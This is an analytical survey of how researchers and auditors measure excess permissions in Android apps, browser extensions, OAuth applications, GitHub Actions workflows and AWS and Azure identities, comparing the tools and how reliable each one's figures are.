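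Stowaway used some special rules when listing an app's calls. An app that shows a web page inside its own screen needs the internet permission, so Stowaway looked for the component that displays web pages as well as for networking calls. It assumed that an app needed the storage permission if its code contained the text "sdcard". When an app used a protected database, such as the phone's contacts, Stowaway couldn't tell whether the app read the data or changed it, so it counted the permissions for both as needed. These rules made Stowaway less likely to flag a needed permission as unused, but they also made it miss some unused permissions.

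Bartel, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface*, write the last two steps as a calculation:

```
inferred = calls × map
gap      = declared − inferred
```

Here `calls` is a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each platform method, and `map` is a grid of zeros and ones with a row for each method and a column for each permission. The multiplication uses "and" and "or" in place of ordinary arithmetic, so the result includes a permission if the app calls at least one method that requires it. If an app declares permissions p1 and p2 but calls only methods that require p1, the gap is p2.

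A single call in the code is enough for a permission to count as used, so a permission that an app uses every minute looks the same as one that appears only in a forgotten line of code.

### How often Stowaway was wrong

In October 2010, Felt and colleagues downloaded 964 apps from Google's market, most of them popular. They used 24 to develop their tool and 40 to check it by hand, then ran it on the other 900. It flagged 323 of these (35.8%) as requesting permissions they didn't use.

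Stowaway flagged 42 permissions as unused in 18 of the 40 apps. The researchers read the code behind each warning and concluded that 3 of the 42 (7%) were wrong, which cleared one app entirely. Two of the wrong warnings came from apps that ran a command-line program, such as the one that reads the phone's system log. The third came from an app that embedded a web page asking for the user's location. The permission map had no entries for either case. The researchers also ran 10 of the 18 apps on their modified Android, and the logs matched the code review each time. They couldn't test all 18, partly because some depended on servers that had moved or changed.

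A harder problem is reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose which method to call while it runs. The code may specify the method only through a piece of text, which the app may assemble from settings on the phone. Developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as supporting several versions of Android in which the same class has different names. Of the 900 apps, 545 used reflection to call the platform. Felt and colleagues dealt with these calls in all but 105 apps, partly by examining 21 popular libraries by hand.

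| Use of reflection | Apps | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355 | 109 | 31% |
| All calls resolved | 440 | 151 | 34% |
| Some calls unresolved | 105 | 56 | 53% |

(The rows add up to 316 flagged apps, seven fewer than the reported total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

If Stowaway couldn't identify a call, it couldn't count the permission the call required, so it might wrongly flag that permission as unused. Felt and colleagues later found several such errors. They also suspected that developers who use reflection in complicated ways make more mistakes, so the 53% probably includes both false warnings and permissions the apps didn't need.

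Without those 105 apps, the rate is 32.7%. Felt and colleagues reduced this by 7% to allow for wrong warnings, which gives 30.4%. The adjustment is rough, because 7% is the share of flagged permissions that were wrong, while the rate is a share of apps. Only 1 of the 18 flagged apps had no excess at all, and adjusting by that share instead would give 30.9%. A bigger problem is that the hand review covered only Stowaway's warnings, so nobody measured how much excess the tool missed. For instance, Stowaway would not flag a camera permission if the app still contained a leftover camera call that no button reaches. The true rate could therefore be higher than 30%.

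Bartel and colleagues avoided the difficulty by discarding the 1,378 of their 2,057 apps that used reflection or loaded extra code while running. Their tool, COPES, flagged 124 of the remaining 679, or 18%. Stowaway had flagged 31% of apps without reflection, so something other than reflection must explain the difference. The apps were from 2012, and COPES tracked only 71 permissions. It left out those that Android checks in the kernel, in C++ code or in its databases, so it missed any app whose only unused permissions were of these kinds. The 18% also describes only the third of the sample that was easiest to analyse.

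### How a wrong map gives a wrong verdict

*Precise Android API Protection Mapping Derivation and Reasoning*, by Aafer, Tao and colleagues, gives the example of `listen`, a method that notifies an app of changes in the phone's state. The permission it requires depends on which changes the app monitors. An app needs ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION to follow the phone's location through the mobile network, and READ_PHONE_STATE or a more privileged alternative to follow the data connection. An earlier map, Axplorer, listed four permissions for `listen` without showing when each applied.

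Suppose an app calls `listen` only to follow the data connection, and its manifest declares READ_PHONE_STATE and ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION. If it makes no other protected calls, the location permission is unneeded. Whether a tool reports this depends on the map's entry:

| Entry for `listen` | Declared permissions counted as needed | Permissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for this use | READ_PHONE_STATE | ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION |
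| All four permissions | Both | None |
| No entry | None | Both |

The analysis can miss overprivilege if a method's entry lists too many permissions, and can report it falsely if the entry is missing. A missing entry often causes no error, though, because an app may call several methods that require the same permission, and one correct entry is enough to count that permission as needed.

An auditor can look for signs that an entry lists too many permissions. With the four-permission entry, the tool would also conclude that the app needs two permissions it never declared. If the app works without them, the entry is probably wrong for that call. Au, Zhou and colleagues (2012) got this result in *PScout* when they analysed 1,260 apps. According to their map, 1,072 of the apps (85%) lacked a permission they needed, compared with 924 according to Stowaway's map. Some developers do forget permissions,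 but it is hard to believe that most apps were broken in this way. Many of the calls must have been in code that seldom or never ran, or must not have required the permission as the app used them.

Google's own annotations would be an imperfect map, because they list some permissions that Android doesn't enforce and omit some that it does. Dawoud and Bugiel, in *Bringing Balance to the Force*, compared the annotations in Android 10 with how the system behaved. For nine methods, the annotation listed a permission that Android didn't enforce. Of 138 methods with no stated permission in three large services, 31 did require one.

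### From PScout to Bamboo

Stowaway's map covered only Android 2.2, because the researchers had to supply some test inputs by hand and would have had to repeat this for each new version. Au and colleagues built PScout to avoid the manual work by analyzing Android's source code instead of running it. PScout finds Android's permission checks, then traces the calls leading to each one back to methods that an app can call. It took 33 hours to process Android 4.0 on a desktop computer of the time, and it worked on four versions without modification. For Android 2.2, it found 17,218 links between methods and permissions, compared with 1,259 in Stowaway's map.

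PScout's larger map hardly changed the results. When Au and colleagues applied both maps to the same calls from the 1,260 apps, Stowaway's flagged 564 apps and PScout's flagged 543. Most of PScout's additional links were for undocumented methods, which only 53 of the apps used. A map's accuracy for the methods that apps commonly call therefore matters much more than its size.

PScout had a different weakness in that it linked methods to permissions they didn't require. Parts of Android communicate by sending messages, and the receiver uses a code in each message to decide what to do. An analysis that ignores the code will link the sender to everything the receiver can do and all the permissions those actions require. Dawoud and Bugiel credit Axplorer, published in 2016, with handling these messages and better identifying the methods apps can reach.

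But as the `listen` example shows, Axplorer still combined all the permissions a method might check into one list. Arcade, which Aafer and colleagues published in 2018, follows each path through a method separately and records the conditions under which Android checks each permission. It can show that a method requires either one permission or another, or requires a permission only if the app passes a certain value. About 41% of the protected methods in standard Android had conditions like these.

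This correction changed how many permissions counted as unneeded. Aafer and colleagues checked apps that phone makers had preinstalled and found an average of 5.7 unneeded permissions per overprivileged app with Axplorer's map and 8.3 with Arcade's. They then reviewed 120 of the apps by hand and confirmed the additional findings in 112. In the other eight, they couldn't work out which values the app passed. If Arcade's figure is about right, analysis with the older map missed nearly a third of the unneeded permissions.

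Dawoud and Bugiel (2021) returned to running Android's methods, partly to find out how good the maps from reading were. Their tool, Dynamo, calls a method repeatedly with different inputs, identities and permissions and watches which checks occur. In four weeks, it tested 2,057 methods in Android 6, of which 951 also appeared in Arcade's map as protected. The comparison had these results:

| Result for the 951 methods | Methods |
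|---|---|
| The two maps matched | 724 (76%) |
| Dynamo found checks that Arcade had missed | 101 (11%) |
| The maps disagreed in other ways | 126 (13%) |

Dawoud and Bugiel examined the 126 disagreements by hand. Arcade was wrong in 30 cases, Dynamo had missed something in 73, and the rest were too complex to settle. In 12 of Arcade's 30 errors, a developer who followed its map would have declared unnecessary permissions, because it listed ones that ordinary developers can request. Dynamo's map also covered 343 protected methods that were missing from Arcade's, and Arcade's covered 247 that were missing from Dynamo's.

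The two tools missed different things. Android sometimes switches from the app's identity to its own in the middle of a method. Arcade stopped following the method there, so it missed later checks in methods that had saved the app's identity before the switch. Dynamo missed paths that its inputs never triggered and services that it could reach only through other services. After Dawoud and Bugiel shared their results, Aafer and colleagues corrected their tool and released a new map, which is a good reason to check one method against the other.

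Bamboo, the 2025 tool by Hu and colleagues, uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to read each method's code and comments. The researchers prompt the model to look for calls that involve permissions and to infer requirements from what the method does, such as using the network or the phone's hardware. Bamboo then generates small test apps that call the selected methods without the permission to see whether Android raises a security error, though some of these tests need correction by hand. Analysing one version of Android costs about $50 and takes 25 hours, so repeating the analysis for each release would be practical.

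| Map for Android 6 | Methods examined | Methods found to require a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | 2,057 | 1,294 |
| Arcade | 4,189 | 1,198 |
| Bamboo | 9,406 | 2,234 |

Bamboo found the most protected methods, but it examined more than twice as many methods as Arcade. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the language model. Bamboo found 929 of the methods in Arcade's map and missed 269. Some of the 269 may be errors in Arcade, but probably not all, so replacing Arcade's map with Bamboo's would create some false warnings. Hu and colleagues did not use their map to look for overprivileged apps. Judging by PScout, the map could have little effect on the overprivilege rate if apps rarely call most of the additional methods.

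An auditor also needs a map for the right version of Android. In their survey of research up to 2022, Solanki and colleagues found that Stowaway's map was no longer available. Axplorer's and Arcade's maps were public, but the programs that made them were not, so other people couldn't update the maps. PScout's program was public, but its maps stopped at Android 5.1. Dynamo and Bamboo are open source, which makes them better starting points for an audit today.

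### Running the app and logging its permission checks

An auditor can find the permissions an app uses by installing it on a version of Android that records permission checks, using its features and collecting the permissions that appear in the log. Felt and colleagues did this with their 10 apps. This approach avoids the problem of reflection, because Android makes the same check however the app chose the method. It also doesn't require a permission map.

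The log has to cover every place where the system enforces permissions. In Android 2.2, the Linux kernel controlled internet access, so a recorder attached only to Android's own permission checker would have missed it. An auditor might then have concluded that a web browser didn't use the internet.

Coverage is the main limit. Au and colleagues tried to improve it with a fuzzer, a program that operates an app by choosing actions on its screens. On a login screen, for example, it enters a username and password and presses the button. They restricted the 543 flagged apps to the permissions that PScout had found necessary, then ran each app with the fuzzer. None of the apps produced a permission error.

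This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The fuzzer reached more than 70% of both the screen elements and the platform calls in the code in only half the apps. It also couldn't trigger code that waits for an outside event, such as data arriving from the network. The version of Android it ran on didn't support phone calls, text messages or GPS, so the test was weakest for some of the most sensitive permissions.

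An auditor who looks only for errors can also miss failures. Dawoud and Bugiel found that when an app lacks a permission, some Android methods return less data or a default value, and others stop without doing anything. An app that has lost a permission it uses may show an empty list instead of crashing. Bamboo's tests could miss the same methods, because they rely on errors. For the same reason, a permission check in the log doesn't prove that the app would fail without it. An auditor should compare what the app does with and without the permission.

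In 2016, Jamrozik and colleagues proposed turning the record of a test run into a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. A test generator explores the app and records the sensitive operations it performs. When people later use the app, the sandbox blocks any sensitive operation that the tests didn't record. This stops an app that behaves well during testing and misbehaves afterwards, but it also blocks legitimate features that the tests never reached. Asking the user about each new operation would reduce this problem but add more prompts.

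### Using both methods on one app

Each method gives a limit on what the app can use:

```
seen in use  ⊆  what the app can use  ⊆  found by reading
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is also on its right. An app can use every permission logged as used, so running it gives a lower bound on the permissions it can use. Reading the code gives a rough upper bound, because it can miss reflective calls, command-line programs and methods that are absent from the map. Unused permissions are counted by subtracting the used ones from the manifest, so reading usually gives too low a count and running too high a count.

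The invented app for delivery drivers declared eight permissions and used five in a month. Suppose its microphone code runs only after an accident, its calendar code belongs to an abandoned feature that no screen leads to, and it has no code that sends or reads text messages.

| Permission | In the code | In the log | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, camera, location, notifications, contacts | yes | yes | Ask whether the job requires it |
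| Microphone | yes | no | File a test accident report |
| Calendar | yes | no | Look for a way to reach the code |
| Text messages | no | no | Remove it and test the app |
| Bluetooth (not declared) | yes | no | Test the parcel scanner and add the permission |

Running the program suggests that three declared permissions are unused, while reading its code suggests that only one is. Two are actually unused: calendar and text messages. With both results, the auditor needs to investigate only the microphone and calendar permissions.

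Sometimes the log shows a permission that reading the code missed. Either the map has a gap or the tool missed a call, so the auditor should be more suspicious of the tool's other warnings. Au and colleagues combined the calls they found in each app's code with those they observed while running it, then looked up the permissions. This helps catch calls made through reflection, at least those that the tests trigger.

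Few published studies both read and run the same apps. Felt and colleagues ran 10 apps, Au and colleagues ran the 543 that PScout flagged, and Bartel and colleagues ran a sample of apps after removing the permissions that COPES had flagged. All three groups ran apps to check warnings they had obtained by reading the code. They did not look for the opposite error, a permission that counts as used only because of code that never runs. To measure that error, a study would have to take the permissions found by reading the code but missing from the log, and investigate each one as in the microphone and calendar rows of the table.

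### How to read a reported overprivilege rate

These studies report shares of overprivileged apps ranging from 18% to 61.5%:

| Tool | Apps | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COPES | 679 without reflection, 2012 | 18% |
| Stowaway | 795 with no unresolved reflection, 2010 | 32.7% |
| Stowaway | 900, including unresolved reflection, 2010 | 35.8% |
| PScout | 1,260 from Google's market | 43% |
| Arcade | 12,043 preinstalled apps, Android 6 and 7 | 61.5% |

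The figures don't form a trend, because the researchers changed the apps, the permissions they counted and the maps all at once. Even with the same map, Stowaway's, the rate was 35.8% for Felt and colleagues' 900 apps and 45% for Au and colleagues' 1,260. Au and colleagues warn that their rates are useful only for comparing the two maps, since their analysis may have missed reflective calls. So their 43% is not a good estimate of how many apps were overprivileged.

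Interpreting a new figure requires knowing which apps the researchers discarded and which permissions they left out. It also helps to know whether they checked the tool's warnings by hand, which shows how many were false. A check of apps that the tool passed would be less common but more valuable, because it would show how many unused permissions the tool missed. If the researchers only ran the apps, the figure is probably too high. If they only read the code, it could be wrong in either direction, since long entries in the map lower it and missing entries raise it.

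The 61.5% from Aafer and colleagues is the most recent of these rates, but it dates from 2018 and covers preinstalled apps, so it is a poor guide to the apps people download. Preinstalled apps can hold powerful permissions that Android doesn't grant to other developers, and they call more of the system's internal methods. The rate also varied by manufacturer, from about 43% at HTC to 74% at Oppo. None of these studies gives a rate for app store apps on a current version of Android, so they don't support using the old "one third" as a present-day figure.

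Aafer and colleagues compare their result with an earlier rate of 86% for preinstalled apps on Android 2.3 to 4.1, and suggest that the situation has improved. It may have, but the earlier rate came from a different tool. If that tool's map lacked entries for internal methods, the tool would have counted some permissions as unused when the apps were using them, and part of the apparent improvement would be due to a better map. Checking this would require analysing the old and new apps with equally accurate maps, one for each version of Android.

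## Declared access against use in browser extensions, OAuth applications and build workflows

Outside Android, published figures for excess access range from 13% of Microsoft 365 apps to 99.8% of automated build jobs on GitHub. Much of the variation comes from differences in how researchers decided what a program needed. They can download a browser extension and read its code, as they can with a phone app. An OAuth application usually runs on its owner's servers, so researchers have had to judge its needs from its description, from what similar applications request, or by withholding access and seeing what fails.

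### Browser extensions

An extension's manifest lists host permissions, which name the sites the extension may reach, and API permissions, which cover browser features such as history and cookies. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions a program can call.) *EmPoWeb* (Somé, 2019) includes a sample manifest that lists `<all_urls>`, `cookies`, `history` and `downloads`. `<all_urls>` is a host permission for every site, so the extension can read and change the user's data anywhere they are logged in, including their bank. The `cookies` permission depends on host permissions, because an extension can read cookies only from the sites they cover.

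In *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions*, Rana and Nagda (2014) compared the permissions declared in each extension's manifest with those its background scripts used. They downloaded the 10,047 most popular extensions in the Chrome Web Store and managed to scan 9,558. They found that 4,602 (48%) had at least one extra permission. Of these, 3,237 had exactly one and 192 had four or more. These counts exclude permissions they considered harmless, such as `notifications`, which over 300 extensions requested without using.

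Rana and Nagda give no error rate, and their 48% figure is probably too high because they assumed that only background scripts could call the browser's protected functions. Somé explains that an extension's own pages, such as its settings page, can also call them, and that scripts it inserts into websites can use the `storage` permission. The 2014 scan would have wrongly flagged any permission that an extension used only in those places.

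A more recent survey, *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), covers far more extensions but counts only the permissions they declare. In March 2024, the researchers found 122,951 Chrome extensions and obtained the manifests of 119,152. Of these, 5,728 (4.8%) declared the `cookies` permission and 40,363 (33.9%) declared access to every site. Across Chrome and Firefox, 54.8% of the extensions with the `cookies` permission could use it on every site.

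Websites use cookies to recognise people who have logged in. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes wrote an extension that copied cookies to a server, then used them to access their own test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook from another browser without a password. Chrome extensions with the `cookies` permission had about 409 million users, although this counts a person once for each such extension they have. Some of these extensions must need the permissions they declare. A password manager, for example, has to work on every site, so the 33.9% isn't a rate of overprivilege.

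Counting permissions can also understate an extension's access. *Chrowned by an Extension* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2023) describes Chrome's `debugger` permission, which can replace nearly all the others. With that permission alone, an extension can run code in tabs, change cookies and intercept traffic. At least 434 extensions used it in June 2022.

Manifest V3, the current manifest format, changed what some extensions can do with their access. *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the older format let an ad blocker inspect each network request and cancel it, through an interface called `webRequest`. Under V3, the ad blocker gives the browser rules that the browser applies through `declarativeNetRequest`. An extension that uses only this interface can't read the traffic, so it can't steal cookies from it.

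A Manifest V3 extension can still declare `webRequest` to read traffic, though in Chrome it can no longer block requests that way. In the 2024 crawl, about one in seven extensions with `declarativeNetRequest` also declared `webRequest` and access to every site. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports that attackers have adapted to V3 by misusing other interfaces and settings. None of these studies compares declared with used permissions under V3. The new format has probably made some ad blockers less dangerous, but there is no good evidence that extensions now over-request less often.

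### Why OAuth use is hard to observe

An application requests OAuth scopes by sending the user's browser to the provider that holds the account, with the scope names in the web address, so researchers can collect the requests easily. *Exploring Privacy Implications in OAuth Deployments* (2021) describes a tool that collects them by simulating a click on a site's sign-in buttons for Google, Facebook, Apple and LinkedIn.

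Once the user approves an OAuth application, its server typically contacts the provider's server directly, so the data never passes through the user's browser. The provider can log every call and compare it with the granted scopes, but the user sees only the access requested on the consent screen, and an outside researcher sees little more.

### Signing in to websites

Many websites let people log in with an account from a provider such as Google or Facebook. Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023), in *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething*, crawled 100,000 popular sites in October 2021 and detected this kind of login on 6,211. They called a scope, or requested permission, non-minimal if it went beyond the least data the provider lets a site request. Of those 6,211 sites, 1,151 (18.53%) requested at least one non-minimal scope.

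A site may have a good reason to request more than the minimum. A dating site, for example, may need a user's age. Dimova and colleagues therefore randomly picked 100 sites that requested more than the minimum, cut each request to minimal scopes and tried to log in.

| Result with minimal scopes | Sites |
|---|---|
| Login worked as before | 65 |
| Login worked, but the site then asked for the missing information | 24 |
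| Login failed or the site showed an error | 11 |

Eight of the 24 sites asked for the information even when the researchers granted the original scopes, so they evidently weren't using what they received. Adding these eight to the 65 gives 73 sites with no sign of use. If the sample is representative, about 12% to 14% of all sites with this kind of login requested something that logging in didn't require. But the test stopped at the first page after login, so a site that needed permission to post on Twitter only when the user pressed a share button would still have counted among the 65.

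Sites request excess access partly because of the scopes that providers offer. Among sites offering Twitter login, 75% requested a non-minimal scope, compared with 8% for Facebook and 3% for Google. Twitter offered only three levels of access, and even the lowest gave access to the user's account settings and the accounts they had blocked. Dimova and colleagues suggest that this gave sites little reason to choose the lowest level.

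Of the 3,000 sites that offered more than one provider, 706 (24%) requested more data through one than through another. Among sites offering both Facebook and Google, 136 requested the user's birthday from Facebook but only 30 requested it from Google, so most of the sites that requested it apparently didn't need it.

The crawler missed many logins. The researchers checked 100 sites where it had found no login, and 18 had one. If that rate holds for all the sites the crawler could reach, it missed about 14,000 logins, more than twice as many as it found. Dimova and colleagues argue that the misses were unrelated to a site's attitude to privacy. If so, the 18.53% would still be about right.

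An application can also request more access than it is granted. In the login test, 28% of the sites with Facebook login requested scopes that never appeared on the user's consent screen, probably because the sites hadn't passed Facebook's review.

### Workplace add-ons

Add-ons for workplace accounts can request far more sensitive access, such as to a whole mailbox. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) reports that 64 of 100 third-party Google Drive apps requested more access than they needed. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports the same for 50 of 62 apps (81%) that use Google accounts. Two of the researchers independently judged each app's needs from its description, then resolved their disagreements.

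A closer check of 11 of the apps included reading the source code where it was public. Zotero's citation tool requested permission to see, edit, create and delete every file in the user's Google Drive, but its code only read and edited citations in particular documents. Canvas, which students use to submit assignments, requested the same access but only read files, so it could have used Google's read-only scope for Drive.

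Other developers had no narrower option. An Uber feature that looks for flight confirmations had to request access to all of the user's email. Li and colleagues also blame coarse scopes for the fact that Doodle, a scheduling service, fetched full calendar entries but displayed only the free times. That example is less convincing, because they mention elsewhere that Google Calendar has a scope for free and busy times.

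Li and colleagues judged Uber against a permission to read only flight details, which Google didn't offer. The 81% therefore includes both careless requests and requests that were too broad because Google had no narrower permission.

They also wrote narrower declarations for 218 apps from Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub. They judged that 176 needed only particular types of operation. All but six could manage with access at installation, while the user was active, or on a schedule. The counts combine the four platforms, so they don't give a rate for Slack alone.

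In Microsoft 365, an app can hold the same scope as a delegated permission, which lets it reach only what the signed-in user can, or as an application permission, which can cover everyone in the organisation. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, found more than 8,000 apps for Teams and Microsoft's other office products, but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They sorted these into 24 topics by description, then used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions differed from those of other apps on the same topic. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps (13%).

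The methods detect unusual apps, which are not always overprivileged. Two notification apps, HubSpot and Applauz, requested permission to read Teams conversations, but they were not flagged because many similar apps requested it too. The methods flagged two other apps for using permissions limited to a particular team or chat, because few apps restrict their access that narrowly.

Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps and concluded that six had permissions that were excessive or hard to justify, but their notes on the individual apps support that conclusion for only four. One of those four was monday.com, a project management service that requested the right to change the sign-in methods of everyone in the organisation. Of the other four apps, TeamOrgChart requested too little for its purpose, and the notes contain no real objection to the remaining three. The researchers didn't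 examine what any of the apps did with its access.

### Automation services

IFTTT ("If This Then That") runs rules across people's online accounts, such as saving each new Instagram picture to Dropbox. It connects to each service through a channel, which offers a fixed list of events and actions. Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled-IFTTT*, measured its excess more directly than the other OAuth studies did, because they tested what its tokens could do:

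1. Obtain a token with the same scope as IFTTT's, for example by registering a similar application with the service.
2. Call each of the service's API functions with that token and again with an invalid one. If the errors differ, the valid token probably has access, even if the test supplied the wrong inputs.
3. Read the documentation to decide which functions could support any event or action in the channel.
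4. Count the other accessible functions as excess.

In a test of 941 functions across 24 IFTTT channels, 18 channels (75%) had access to functions they didn't need, 26 on average. Across all the channels, 66% of the accessible functions supported no event or action. For example, the Google Drive token could delete files, although no IFTTT rule could.

These figures are conservative for the channels tested. When the researchers weren't sure whether a channel needed a function, they tended to count it as needed. They also assumed that the user wanted every rule the channel allowed, whereas someone with a single rule needs much less access. But the 24 channels weren't a random sample of IFTTT's 297. Only 69 were measurable, and the researchers deliberately included all 16 of those that controlled physical devices. The data are also from 2016.

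### Build workflows and the effect of defaults

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs such as testing or publishing software when something happens in a repository. A workflow file describes the jobs. GitHub gives each job a temporary token for that repository, separate from the personal tokens that users create. The workflow's author can limit the token in the file:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
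  issues: write
```

This job can read the code and write to the issues, but it can't change the code. The limit matters because jobs often run third-party actions, which are packages of other people's code that can use the job's token.

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. They classed 99.8% as overprivileged because these workflows had read-write access to the repository instead of read-only.

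Nearly all of that excess probably came from a default, since developers are unlikely to have decided for each of some 446,000 workflows that its jobs needed write access. At the time, the token could read and write unless someone restricted it, so a workflow file that didn't mention permissions produced a job with write access.

The 99.8% may also be somewhat too high. Some jobs need write access, for example to publish a release, and a repository's owner can make the token read-only in settings that outsiders can't see. Parkinson and colleagues cite the figure as evidence that systems rarely achieve least privilege. It supports that claim, but it is poor evidence of how much access developers would request if they had to ask for it.

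In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts. Existing organisations and repositories kept their settings, and a new repository in an older organisation still inherits its setting. Six months later, Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions* (2023) still described the system as an "opt-out permission model" and criticised the most popular repositories for failing to manage build permissions. The 99.8% figure has presumably fallen since, but measuring the drop would require a new count.

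A read-only default makes the declaration more informative, because an author whose job needs write access has to declare it. But an author in a hurry can still write `permissions: write-all` and restore write access to everything.

Tools can help workflow authors find a smaller set of permissions. GitHub's Security Lab offers one that records the API calls a job makes and recommends the permissions that would have covered them. It can miss permissions needed by a step that didn't run, such as a release that happens twice a year. StepSecurity, a security company, instead keeps a catalogue of the permissions that common third-party actions need, which works like a permission map.

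Results from different security scanners for workflow files are hard to compare. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) tested several scanners on 596 workflows and found large differences in the number and kind of weaknesses they reported, because their developers had defined the weaknesses differently. A drop in the number of reported weaknesses could therefore reflect a change of scanner.

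Dimova and colleagues found that Facebook's consent screen selected every scope by default and put the list behind an extra click, while Google's newer screen showed the list immediately with no scopes selected. They didn't measure how many scopes people granted on each screen, but people probably grant more on Facebook's.

### The two measures side by side

| Study | Programs | Share of programs flagged | Share of accessible functions unneeded | Reason for flagging a program |
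|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rana and Nagda | 9,558 Chrome extensions | 48% | – | Background scripts didn't use a declared permission |
| Dimova and colleagues | 6,211 websites | 18.5% | – | Site requested more than the provider's minimum |
| *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* | 100 Google Drive apps | 64% | – | App requested more than it needed to function |
| Li and colleagues | 62 Google apps | 81% | – | Description didn't call for all the access |
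| Longo and colleagues | 1,069 Microsoft 365 apps | 13% | – | Permissions differed from those of similar apps |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 24 IFTTT channels | 75% | 66% | Token opened functions that no rule could use |
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 GitHub workflows | 99.8% | – | Token could write to the repository |

The fourth column is nearly empty because it requires a count of everything each program could do. Rana and Nagda, for instance, report results that add up to 6,866 extra permissions, but not how many permissions the extensions declared in total. For OAuth applications, the providers can best fill the gap because they know which functions each scope opens and can log which ones an application calls.

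## Finding unused cloud permissions from access records in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

A company that runs software on AWS, Azure or Google Cloud can see much of what OAuth researchers can't, because the provider checks every request and shares some of its records with the customer. An auditor can compare what an identity is allowed to do with what it has done, without reading any code. An identity can be a person's account or a workload identity, an account that a program or service uses. The records have gaps, which differ between providers.

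### Last-accessed data in AWS

The quickest place to start in AWS is last-accessed data, which shows when an identity last tried to use each service its policies allow. AWS keeps these dates for at least 400 days in most regions, and new activity appears within about four hours. The data also includes dates for individual actions, but AWS began tracking these in April 2020 for S3 file storage, in April 2021 for virtual machines, IAM and Lambda, and in May 2023 for everything else.

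The action dates cover only management actions, such as creating or deleting a resource. They leave out data events, which include reading and writing the records inside a database. Suppose an online shop uses the policy that allows every DynamoDB action on the Books table, and it looks up books all day with `GetItem`. Last-accessed data will show that the shop used DynamoDB but never used `DeleteTable`, which deletes the whole table. It won't show that the shop uses `GetItem`, or whether it has ever used `DeleteItem` to remove a single book.

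To find out, the auditor needs CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every account automatically gets a searchable record of the past 90 days of management events in each region. This record excludes data events. The customer has to turn on logging for those on chosen resources, and AWS may charge extra for it. Earlier data events aren't logged, so the auditor must wait for a record to build up.

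Last-accessed data can mislead in other ways. It counts failed attempts, so a service can look used even if AWS refused every request. It also omits `iam:PassRole`, which lets an identity hand a role to an AWS service. This omission is serious because someone who can pass an administrator's role to a program they control may gain the administrator's access.

The list of permitted services comes only from policies attached to the identity, directly or through a group. It omits access granted by a policy on a storage folder. It also doesn't account for organisation-wide limits, so it can include services that the identity couldn't have used.

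### Findings and generated policies

Checking identities one at a time would take too long in a large company. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer checks them continuously and reports unused roles, passwords, access keys and permissions. The customer chooses a window of 1 to 365 days, and the tool examines only access that has existed for the whole window, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. With a 365-day window, it will ignore a six-month-old role that no one has used.

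The tool can report any unused service, but it can report an unused action only if last-accessed data tracks it. In the bookshop, it could flag `DeleteTable` but not `DeleteItem`.

AWS charges for these findings by the number of roles and users. In May 2026, it added a version to Security Hub, its console for security teams, at no extra cost to Security Hub customers (AWS, 2026). That version always uses a 90-day window, rechecks its findings every 24 hours, and closes a finding if the identity starts using the access.

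AWS can also write a narrower policy in two ways. In one, Access Analyzer removes the permissions the identity hasn't used from the existing policy. AWS notes that this keeps the policy's resource limits and other conditions, so the bookshop's access would still be limited to the Books table.

The other way starts from the log. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that reads up to 90 days of CloudTrail events and drafts a policy from the actions it finds, with placeholders for the resource names. The tool ignores data events even if the customer has logged them, so for the bookshop it could at best list DynamoDB as a service in use and leave the administrator to add the actions. An administrator who doesn't know which actions the shop needs may add them all.

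The draft policy can also allow too much, because the tool reads denied requests as well as successful ones. If a program repeatedly tried to do something it had no permission for, the draft could allow it. AWS tells customers to use CloudTrail, not this tool, for auditing.

### Expanding a wildcard

An auditor can't subtract used actions from `dynamodb:*` until they know what the asterisk stands for. AWS publishes machine-readable files that list the actions of each service, and the comparison then takes five steps:

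1. Collect every policy that applies to the identity, including those it gets through groups.
2. Replace each pattern with all the action names it matches, and keep the resource limits beside them.
3. Remove the actions that another policy denies.
4. Separate the actions that AWS tracks from those it doesn't.
5. Subtract the used actions from the tracked ones, and list the untracked ones as unknown.

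The fourth step became easier in July 2025, when AWS (2025) began listing in the files which actions its last-accessed data and policy generator support. The names in a log can also differ from the names in a policy. For example, a program that calls the S3 operation `ListBuckets` needs the permission `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`. In November 2025, AWS (2025) began publishing which permissions each operation requires, the kind of permission map that researchers had to reconstruct for Android.

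Leaving out the fifth step's "unknown" list can change the result a great deal. Suppose a pattern matches 50 actions, of which AWS tracks 30, and the identity used 6 of those. An auditor will report that the identity used 12% of its permissions if they count the 20 untracked actions as unused, or 20% if they exclude them. The identity may have used anywhere from 6 to 26 of the 50 actions, or 12% to 52%.

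To work out what an Azure role grants, the auditor must subtract the actions it excludes from those it allows. The Contributor role, for example, allows `*` but excludes a few actions, mainly ones that grant access to other people. Parisel's search of Azure's catalogue showed that a wildcard pattern can also match actions in a service its writer never had in mind, so the auditor should use a program to expand it rather than do so by eye.

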